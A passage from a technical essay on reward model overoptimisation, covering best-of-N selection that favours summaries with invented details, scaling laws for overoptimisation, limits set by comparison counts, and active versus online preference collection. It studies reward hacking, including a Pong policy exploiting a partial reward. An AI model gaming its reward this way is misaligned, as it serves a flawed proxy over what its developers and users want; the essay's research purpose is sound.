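The problem is easiest to see in best-of-N sampling, where only the number of samples changes. Suppose a language model invents a detail in 1% of its summaries. The true scores of the other 99% are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. A summary with an invented detail has a true score of −2, but the reward model gives it 5.

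This reward model would look excellent on held-out comparisons, because it orders 98% of random pairs correctly. The table shows what happens when it picks the best of N summaries:

| N | Chance that a sample contains an invented detail | Winner's average score | Winner's average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.6 | 0.3 |
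| 256 | 92% | 4.8 | −1.6 |

With 4 samples, the winner is usually the best of four sound summaries. With 256, at least one sample nearly always contains an invented detail, and a sample with one always wins. The reward model is the same in every row, but invented details appear in 1% of ordinary summaries and in 92% of those selected from 256 samples.

Best-of-N selects only from outputs sampled from the starting policy. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, how easily best-of-N finds a rare error therefore depends on how often the policy produces that error and how many samples are drawn. Reinforcement learning can go further because it makes a high-scoring output more common once the policy has produced it.

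Random errors spread evenly over all outputs do less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analysed a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the reward and the noise are both normally distributed with a variance of 1, noise makes up half of the winner's score on average. The best of 16 outputs would score 2.5 and have a true reward of 1.25, and the best of 256 would score 4.0 and have a true reward of 2.0. With more outputs, the developer would overestimate the winner by more, but the winner's true reward would still rise. It would fall only if the errors were different, for example if they were worst among the highest-scoring outputs.

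Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how large N can safely be. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied questions that have right and wrong answers. Going from one sample to two helps if the reward model scores a random right answer above a random wrong one more than half the time. With many samples, only the highest scores in each group matter. If the scores are normally distributed and vary more among wrong answers, a wrong answer will eventually win, even if right answers have the higher average. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

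$$N^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of right answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are those of wrong ones.

Suppose right answers score one point higher than wrong answers on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the reward model orders 73% of right–wrong pairs correctly and $N^\star$ is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the reward model orders 71% correctly and $N^\star$ is about 7. The formula is a rough approximation that ignores how often the policy answers correctly, but it shows that two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can tolerate very different amounts of selection.

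Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under mild conditions, the true reward from best-of-N either moves in only one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. A developer who can measure true reward therefore has at most one turning point to find. In their toy example, output quality peaks around the 92nd percentile of the reward model's scores and falls above that. The true reward is highest at N = 12 or 13, and by N = 100 it has lost 60% of its peak value.

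*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem beyond text, in models that control robots. As N grew, best-of-N sampling increasingly selected actions with overoptimistic scores.

### The first systematic measurement

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take many judgements at every level of optimisation. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the labels had no noise. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

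As they optimised a policy against each small reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant $\alpha$ measures how quickly optimisation improves the gold score at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ would therefore double the highest achievable gain and quadruple the KL divergence at which the score starts to fall.

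For best-of-N they calculated the KL divergence as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Strictly, this is an upper bound, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes. They chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested it with N up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

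One example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the small reward model's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. With 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which the small model scored 0.90 and the gold model −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results for a single question are erratic, but this last score also shows that the gold model's ratings can differ from a sensible person's judgment. The experiment measures only how far the small reward models depart from the gold one, so it can't detect errors they share.

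Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach the same gain and to overoptimise, so a KL budget that suits one method can't be used unchanged for the other. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### The 2,000-comparison threshold

With more comparisons, gold scores were higher and overoptimisation was milder. But below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance, so optimising against them achieved little. Beyond that point they all improved, and larger ones generally improved faster.

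Perhaps the small datasets had simply provided too few training steps. Gao and colleagues tested this by training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times over:

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| Always predicting 50% | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The extra passes made no difference to the gold score, while four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A developer can't make up for a short session by training longer on the comparisons it produced.

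The threshold probably doesn't apply generally. Larger reward models didn't cross it much earlier than small ones, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues warned that this might be a quirk of their setup. Their prompts also covered a broad range of instructions, while Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 labels to teach a style. Tao and colleagues got useful reward models from 1,000 comparisons by building on a language model's embeddings.

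### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found smooth trends for the size of the reward model but no comparably clean ones for the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed a formula for the missing relationship. They start from a very simple model:

- There is a fixed collection of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
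- Each prompt makes some of these responses suitable. A response is suitable with probability $p$, whatever its reward.
- The developer chooses $M$ pairs without knowing any rewards or which responses later prompts will make suitable. A judge then labels each pair once.
- The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without any information about their rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$.
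- The trained policy can use all the labels, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed a budget $K$.

The third assumption describes single-session collection. If $\Delta$ is the trained policy's average gain in true reward over the starting policy, then

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm is natural. The bound applies to every method of fitting a reward model, whether the labels are always correct or follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

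The proof treats the two limits separately. The number of comparisons sets one of them, because $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses. The labels provide no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average. At best, the policy can choose the highest-reward suitable response in the data, which contains at most $2pM$ suitable responses on average.

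Let $Z$ be that response's reward minus $\mu$, or zero if the number would be negative. For any positive number $t$, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ over all the candidates, where $R$ is a candidate's reward. Each term in the sum averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, because the rewards are normal. The average of $e^{tZ}$ is therefore at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

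$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \;\le\; \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and choosing the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the bound.

The limit from $K$ has the same form. A standard inequality relates the difference in a quantity's average under two distributions to the KL divergence between them. Here it gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any $t > 0$, and minimising over $t$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the square-root growth in the first part of Gao's curves.

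Aouad and colleagues also showed how to get fairly close to the upper bound. The developer picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair, which takes at most $M$ comparisons. Correct labels give the full ranking of these responses. With noisy labels, the developer ranks responses by their share of wins, and the loss from misplaced responses shrinks towards zero as $M$ grows. When $M$ is very large and the KL budget isn't the tighter limit, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper bound.

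### From 600 comparisons to 300,000

If every response suits every prompt ($p = 1$) and the KL budget is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log 1{,}201} \approx 3.77\,\sigma \quad\text{for 600 comparisons}$$

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log 600{,}001} \approx 5.16\,\sigma \quad\text{for 300,000 comparisons}$$

Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 37%, and raising it by another 37% would take about 35 billion comparisons. The gains are small because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Most new responses are worse than the best one so far, however carefully people judge them.

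The percentage depends on $p$, however. If fewer responses suit each prompt, the ceiling is lower but extra comparisons raise it faster:

| $p$ | Ceiling with 600 comparisons | Ceiling with 300,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77σ | 5.16σ | 37% |
| 0.1 | 3.10σ | 4.69σ | 51% |
| 0.005 | 1.97σ | 4.00σ | 103% |

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena. They divided each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, which a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They judged each reward model by the average gold score of its picks at the best value of N.

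For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain. Lines in $\sqrt M$ and $M$ explained 80.3% and 57.1%, so the sharply diminishing returns are well established in this setting. The smallest datasets had far fewer than 2,000 comparisons, yet there was no sign of a threshold at that size.

The pattern held with noisy labels, which the researchers tested on the two smaller reward models. They drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, so about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, and the law explained 95–96% of the variation. The law also held for a method that can select any response but is more likely to select higher-scoring ones, which is an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

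### What the experiment leaves open

The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, almost the same as $\sqrt{\log M}$. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%. For the two larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better with noiseless labels. But the two curves are hard to tell apart with any two-constant fit, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise.

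The choice of formula makes some difference to forecasts. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the earlier gain under one formula and 74% under the other. Under either, a developer would pay for a hundred times as much data and gain less than the previous increase provided.

A more serious problem is that the number of prompts grew along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt always contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Part of the improvement must come from the greater variety of prompts, and the experiment can't show how much. (The number of training updates also rose, from one to 500.)

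The earlier formula for dividing comparisons among prompts suggests that this matters a lot. With variation between prompts as large as in that example, 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts would estimate an average preference about as precisely as 4,900 comparisons on 4,900 different prompts. A developer who collects one comparison per prompt might therefore do much better with a small dataset than these results suggest, and the returns from further comparisons might follow a different curve.

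The theory also leaves out generalisation, the main reason to train a reward model. In the proof, labels give no information about responses that nobody has compared. Every test response in the experiment was new, so the theory, taken literally, would predict no gain. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, but nobody knows its value for a real dataset.

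If the true reward were a weighted sum of a few features, the ceiling wouldn't apply. A few thousand well-chosen comparisons could determine the weights accurately, and the reward model could then pick the best of a million new responses. The bound describes the opposite extreme, where each response has to be judged separately. Real preferences are presumably somewhere in between, so the close fit is a useful empirical finding but doesn't confirm its proposed explanation.

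The researchers used no human labels, and they selected from existing responses instead of training a policy. They list using human labels and training a policy as future work. The gold scores also weren't quite normally distributed. In four prompts they examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

### How far to optimise

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. If $K$ is much smaller, the policy can't use everything learned from the comparisons. If $K$ is much larger, the number of comparisons limits improvement more tightly than $K$ does, so moving further from the starting policy can't raise the maximum improvement but gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors.

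With ten times as many comparisons, the KL budget should rise by $\log 10$, or about 2.3. For best-of-N, whose KL divergence is roughly $\log N - 1$, that allows ten times as many samples. The all-pairs scheme replaces $\log(1+2pM)$ with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, which would allow only about three times as many. Under either formula, a developer should optimise harder as the dataset grows, but the two give different amounts.

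It is even less help in choosing a starting value. With $p = 1$ and 10,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is 9.2, which corresponds to best-of-N with about 27,000 samples. Yet best-of-N can start to fail at a much smaller N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Performance fell once N exceeded 16, where the KL divergence is only 1.8.

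The theory doesn't explain this fall because it assumes an ideal reward model, which predicts each response's average true reward given all the labels. Such a model's scores are right on average even for the responses it selects, so optimising harder against it could stop raising the average true reward but could never lower it. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, and how badly they fail depends on their particular errors as well as on $M$.

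The budget is even harder to interpret for reinforcement learning. The training runs that Ye and colleagues cited reached a KL divergence above 25, and $\log M$ would equal 25 only with 72 billion comparisons. This doesn't prove that those policies were overoptimised, because reinforcement learning uses up KL divergence so inefficiently. A KL penalty may not solve the problem either. Most of Gao's experiments had no such penalty, and adding one had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though this result may depend on the training settings.

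A developer can look for the turning point if some measure of true reward is available. Khalaf and colleagues calculate the best N from a set of responses that have both a reward-model score and a true score. The responses that matter most are those the reward model scores highest, but nobody can identify them during a single session because the reward model doesn't exist yet. A random sample collected beforehand would contain few of them. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge, or a better reward model that takes too much computation for everyday use. Either could supply the missing scores after the session, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the reward model it is checking.

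Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no true scores. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the reward model's scores for a question, assumes that the group with the higher average contains the right answers, and stops sampling near $N^\star$. This assumption fails when the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average, which is when stopping matters most.

Another option is soft best-of-N, which relies less on the single highest score. It picks a sample at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the sample's score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly high scores are favoured. In the robot experiments, a moderate $\lambda$ did modestly better than always taking the top-scoring of 75 candidates, but no value of $\lambda$ was best for both safety and task success. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead applies pessimism to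 best-of-N, without retraining the reward model.

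## What repeated rounds add

A developer who can go back to the annotators doesn't have to guess where overoptimisation begins, because people can judge what the policy produces now. The developer can also use the answers so far to choose better questions, which get more information out of existing outputs. New outputs from the improved policy can then fill gaps in coverage.

### Asking where reward models disagree

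Active querying requires an estimate of what the reward model doesn't know. A single model's predictions can't provide one, since a prediction of 50% may mean that people are split or that the model has learned nothing about the pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked about the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. For example:

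| Pair | Predicted chance that clip A wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 95%, 95%, 95% | 0 |
| 3 | 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.11 |

The models' predictions agree for the first two pairs, so another answer about either pair would probably change the models little. At least two of the models' predictions for the third pair must be wrong, so it is the best pair to ask about.

On some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better than choosing the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. The researchers called this variance a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the answer. A script supplied the labels in this test, so the result can't be due to people finding the selected clips confusing. Three models may be too few to measure uncertainty well, and the clips with the most variance may be unusual ones that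 the policy will rarely produce again.

### Choosing ten questions at once

Waiting for each answer before choosing the next question can be very slow. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, studied five simulated tasks in which the reward was a weighted sum of a few known features. Finding the best next question took between 79 and 189 seconds, depending on the task. At 79 seconds each, 150 questions about driving would keep a person waiting for more than three hours. Choosing ten questions at a time cut the wait to about 5.5 seconds per question, or 14 minutes in total. (Part of this saving came from choosing among pairs sampled in advance, which the slower method didn't do.)

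The ten questions that look most informative individually may be almost the same question. Bıyık and Sadigh's best method removes the near-duplicates:

1. The computer samples 500,000 pairs of behaviours before the first question.
2. It keeps the 200 pairs whose answers would be most informative, given what it has learned about the person's weights.
3. It finds the two most similar pairs on this list and removes the less informative one.
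4. It repeats step 3 until ten pairs remain.
5. The person judges all ten, and the computer updates its estimate of the weights before choosing the next batch.

The guarantee for this method is weak. In the worst case, a batch of ten could be worth only as much as its single best question, so the method could need ten times as many questions as choosing them one by one. In a simulation with noisy answers, the gap was smaller. One-by-one selection learned the weights with the fewest questions, this batch method came next, and random questions did worst. On two of the other tasks, one-by-one selection did poorly, perhaps because the search for the best question got stuck.

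Ten people answered 150 questions each about driving and about tossing a ball into a basket. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving and about 100 to learn reasonable tossing. No group answered randomly chosen questions, so the study doesn't measure how many answers selecting the questions saved.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) presents a neater way to balance information against variety. The method first gives each question $i$ a score $q_i$, the mutual information between its answer and the person's weights. This is how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the weights, on average. If the three predictions for the third pair in the table above were equally plausible, that pair would score 0.35 bits, while the first two pairs would score zero.

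They then measure the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every two questions on a scale from 0 to 1. With the settings that adjust the balance left at 1, the value of a batch is the determinant of a matrix with entries $q_i S_{ij} q_j$. For a batch of two questions, this is

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1 - S_{12}^2)$$

Suppose the developer has already chosen a question with a score of 1 and wants a second:

| Candidate's score | Similarity to the first question | Value of the batch |
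|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The second candidate gives the best batch, because the first is informative but repeats the question already chosen, and the third is different but almost useless. There are about 22 million billion ways to choose ten questions from 200, so the method adds one question at a time, always the one that most increases the batch's value. Biyik and colleagues describe this as their best-performing batch method.

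### Adaptive questions about fixed responses

For language models, the most useful test of adaptive questions keeps the responses fixed, so improvements in the policy can't affect the result. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight language models respond to each prompt. A reward model with an ensemble of small output networks estimated each response's score and the uncertainty of that score. A selection rule then picked two responses, a large language model judged them, and the reward model trained on the new labels before the next batch.

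The rule for choosing which responses to compare mattered a great deal. Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2 ± 0.5, response B at 0 ± 0.5, and response C at 0.5 ± 2. InfoMax picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, which is B and C, because C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 12% to 95%. DeltaUCB, one of Melikidze and colleagues' own rules, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, which is A and C, because A could be as much as 4 points better. Their other rule, DRTS, draws random plausible scores for the responses and picks one response with a high draw and one with a low draw.

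They used the finished datasets to train new reward models, which they tested on RewardBench 2, and new policies, which they tested on four general benchmarks. The policies trained by DPO, directly on the comparisons. The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points:

| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
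| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, at least a sixfold reduction in data. But this is weak evidence for the value of adapting to earlier answers, because a simpler method produced an even better policy without any labels. That method always paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and assumed the larger model's response was better. The resulting policy's lead came from one benchmark, and DRTS was slightly ahead on the other three taken together. Most of the gain for policies therefore seems to come from pairing a good response with a poor one, which a developer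 can also do in a single session.

The results for reward models are better evidence for adaptive questions. DeltaUCB beat random pairs by 6 points and did slightly better than the rule that had all 30 responses judged, while the fixed Qwen pairing did badly. However, it took 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match a reward model trained on the full dataset without active selection, which is only about a third fewer pairs. Random pairs also did well, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the pairs' diversity.

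InfoMax did worse than random pairs for policies. For reward models, it was ahead by 1.9 points, just under the 2 points the researchers treat as significant. As in the 2017 robotics experiments, asking for preferences where the model is most uncertain was unreliable.

No people took part in the study. The method requires thirty models to respond to every prompt, so it makes sense only when the developer pays much more for judgements than for computation.

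### Why new outputs help

Comparisons of a policy's own outputs can correct errors that hardly appeared in the first round. In the earlier best-of-N example, invented details appeared in 1% of ordinary summaries but in 92% of summaries selected from 256 samples, because the reward model overrated them. Suppose the developer can now buy another 100 comparisons:

| Summaries in each pair | Pairs in which exactly one has an invented detail |
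|---|---|
| Two ordinary summaries | 2 |
| Two selected summaries | 15 |
| One of each | 91 |

Only the pairs in the last column give direct evidence about invented details, because a feature that both summaries share cancels out of the comparison. Comparing two selected summaries is much better than repeating the first round, but it still wastes most of the questions because both summaries usually contain the same fault. Pairing old outputs with new ones works best for finding a fault that most new outputs already have.

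Mixed pairs are less useful for ranking two good outputs, as the example from Li and Yan showed, so a developer needs both mixed and unmixed pairs. Ziegler and colleagues mostly asked about sets of four outputs from the current policy. To measure progress, they also asked about sets with two outputs from the current policy and two from the original model, and they could also train on these answers.

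More frequent rounds catch a fault earlier. When invented details appear in only 10% of the policy's summaries, 18% of random pairs contain exactly one summary with an invented detail, so a few hundred comparisons would provide plenty of evidence of the fault before it affects most summaries.

### Removing the later rounds

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested reward learning without later rounds by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, when the policy was still acting randomly. The robotics tasks used 700 scripted labels and the Atari games about 5,000. The reward models learned only part of the true reward, and the policies then maximised that part. In Pong, a policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play by repeating the same sequence of shots indefinitely. A random player probably produces few clips of winning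 a point, so the reward model had little chance to learn that winning was good.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to keep giving feedback while the policy trains. Their experiment is strong evidence of this for policies trained from scratch, but language models usually start with passable outputs. A first round comparing real summaries covers far more of what matters than a first round comparing random movements.

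Ziegler and colleagues compared single-session and online collection with language models and human labels. The online schedule put more labels early, so that three quarters of the later labels arrived in the first half of training. Human judges then compared the two policies:

| Task | Labels for each policy | Preferred the online policy | Preferred the single-session policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful stories | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
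| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, but its table of results gives 64%.)

Online collection made no difference to style, but it seems to have helped with summaries. The researchers noticed that the single-session policy's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate, and they called online collection necessary for their best summaries. With 1,024 texts per comparison, sampling error is only about 1.5 points, but each policy came from a single training run. The erratic results from different numbers of labels suggest that luck in training can produce gaps almost as large as the apparent advantage of online collection. The advantage is still likely to be real because it appeared on both summary tasks, though its size is uncertain.

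Results were less consistent on an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries. The online policy led by about 3 points on news articles but only 0.1 on Reddit posts, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that the larger gap might be mostly noise.

Online collection also made it harder to check the labels. The labelling company mixed in test questions with known answers to catch careless workers, but these questions showed text from the original model, so they became easier to recognise as the policy changed. The researchers blamed this difficulty for their failure to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences. The single-session labels were checked no better, because the company collected them through the same fast system. A single session with time for proper checks might have done better than the table suggests.

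### Four methods on the same 200,000 prompts

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger experiment with simulated choices. They compared single-session, periodic and online collection with a fourth method they call information-directed exploration. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and a simulated annotator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made one choice per prompt.

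In the single-session version, the researchers saved copies of the policy at regular intervals during training and kept the one that did best on 1,000 test prompts. With periodic collection, they repeated the whole process every 25,600 choices.

The online version worked in small steps:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The simulated annotator judges two random responses to each prompt.
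3. The reward model makes a small update based on the 64 choices.
4. The policy makes a small update, using the judged pairs and also the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses to each prompt.
5. The policy also learns from the reward model's scores on 64 further prompts, which need no choices from the annotator.

Information-directed exploration changes step 2. It selects the pair on which an ensemble disagrees most, as in 2017, but the ensemble has 100 members instead of three. Each member adds two small networks to the main reward estimate. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the choices. Where the data contain relevant comparisons, the second network learns to correct for the random one, so the members come to agree. Elsewhere the random differences remain, so the members still disagree. The added networks increase the model's size by well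 under 5%.

For each prompt, the method calculates every member's prediction for all 120 possible pairs of the sixteen responses. It then collects a preference for the pair whose predicted choice probability has the highest variance across members. One prompt was a question about whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

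### The affirmative nudge

Online training of this kind tends to collapse. In earlier online algorithms, the win rate rose for a while and then fell sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a very small change to the policy's update. For a prompt $X$ and two responses $Y$ and $Y'$, the main part of the update is

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla \ln \pi(Y|X)$$

where $p$ is the reward model's probability that $Y$ beats $Y'$, and $\nabla \ln \pi(Y|X)$ is the direction that makes $Y$ more likely. The small positive number $\epsilon$ is the affirmative nudge. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions.

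Suppose $p$ is 0.7. Without the nudge, the signal is +0.2 for the better response and −0.2 for the worse one, so the two cancel. With a nudge of $\epsilon = 0.05$, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. Training would still favor the better response, but on balance it would make the policy more likely to write both.

Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. In the textbook version of this algorithm, adding a constant to every signal has no effect on average, because making one sampled response more likely makes the others less likely. Their policy instead chooses each word from only the five most likely, so the nudge moves probability towards words the policy can choose and away from the rest. This may stop the policy from drifting towards text that the reward model has never scored, though they don't test this explanation.

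A developer can also avoid the collapse by keeping a policy from before it happens or by lowering the learning rate, but both methods gave worse results than the nudge.

### Where the tenfold gain comes from

Information-directed exploration matched the win rate of single-session collection with fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000. Both win rates are against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts.

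This tenfold saving combines several changes. The experiment included three of the four possible combinations of fixed or changing outputs with random or selected pairs:

| | Random pairs | Pairs selected by variance |
|---|---|---|
| The starting policy writes the responses | Single-session | Not tested |
| The current policy writes the responses | Online | Information-directed |

Asghari and colleagues report that periodic and online collection both did much better than a single session, and that information-directed exploration did best. They describe the gains from new outputs and from better questions as enormous, but they present these results as curves and give a number only for the total saving, so we can't tell precisely how much each contributed.

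The missing combination matters to a developer who has only one session. The "Positive" and "Neutral" example came from the ensemble before it was trained on any choices. The developer could therefore select that pair without returning to the annotators, by generating sixteen responses to each prompt and asking about two that differ. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues, which found that choosing questions by uncertainty can greatly improve a reward model even when the language model never changes. Some of the tenfold saving may therefore be available in a single session.

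Other differences favoured the online methods. Their policies trained on the best and worst of sixteen responses, while the single-session policy trained on random pairs. They also had the nudge, which doesn't appear in the description of single-session training. Neither change requires new labels, so a developer could try both with a fixed dataset. The researchers say they developed all four methods by trial and error. They may have found that these changes didn't help the single-session version, but they don't report such a test.

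They do report that the ensemble's larger output network didn't improve the other methods. They also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. This beat the single-session method but wasn't competitive with their full online method, so fresh choices alone don't account for the whole gain.

### How far to trust the result

The simulated annotator is the largest reason for caution. It always chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, without the fatigue or shifting standards that affect people's choices. It supplied both the training choices and the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would look better on this test. Asghari and colleagues argue that the annotator is much larger than the policy, which makes its choices complex enough to resemble people's. That makes the learning problem realistic, but people might not like the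 resulting policy.

Selection by variance may also work less well with human annotators. Hejna and Sadigh found that people often saw no difference within the pairs for which their reward models' predictions varied most. The simulated annotator responds to any difference in its own scores, however small.

The researchers built the single-session baseline themselves, and they say they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. A stronger baseline, with varied responses and carefully selected pairs, could reduce the tenfold figure substantially. The researchers say earlier work on active exploration found savings of two to five times and used a narrower range of prompts. Melikidze and colleagues' sixfold saving for policies is of a similar size but came from fixed responses. A tenfold saving is therefore plausible for a method that combines several improvements,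 but it isn't a reliable estimate of what a developer would save by adding rounds to a well-designed project.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million choices with their method would match one billion in a single session. They fitted a curve of this form to each method's win rates:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of choices, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If both methods had the same $b$, the saving would be the same at every $n$. A larger $b$ for the online method makes the saving grow without limit as $n$ increases.

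The projection therefore depends heavily on the ratio between the two values of $b$. If we fix the saving at ten times for 20,000 choices, the curve gives the following savings at one million:

| Ratio of the two values of $b$ | Saving at one million choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 times |
| 2 | 500 times |
| 2.2 | 1,100 times |

A thousandfold saving implies a ratio of about 2.2. A small error in the fitted curves would change the answer by hundreds of times.

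The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is a guess that depends on extending two curves far beyond the data. The experiment used at most 200,000 choices. Extending the online curve to one million choices, five times that number, is a fairly ordinary extrapolation, but the single-session curve has to be extended to one billion, 5,000 times that number. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every time. If gaps in coverage stop the single-session policy from improving past some point, no number of choices would let it match the online method, and the thousandfold figure would be too low. If the 9-billion-parameter policy reaches its own limits first, the online curve would flatten and the figure would be too high.

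### The price of another round

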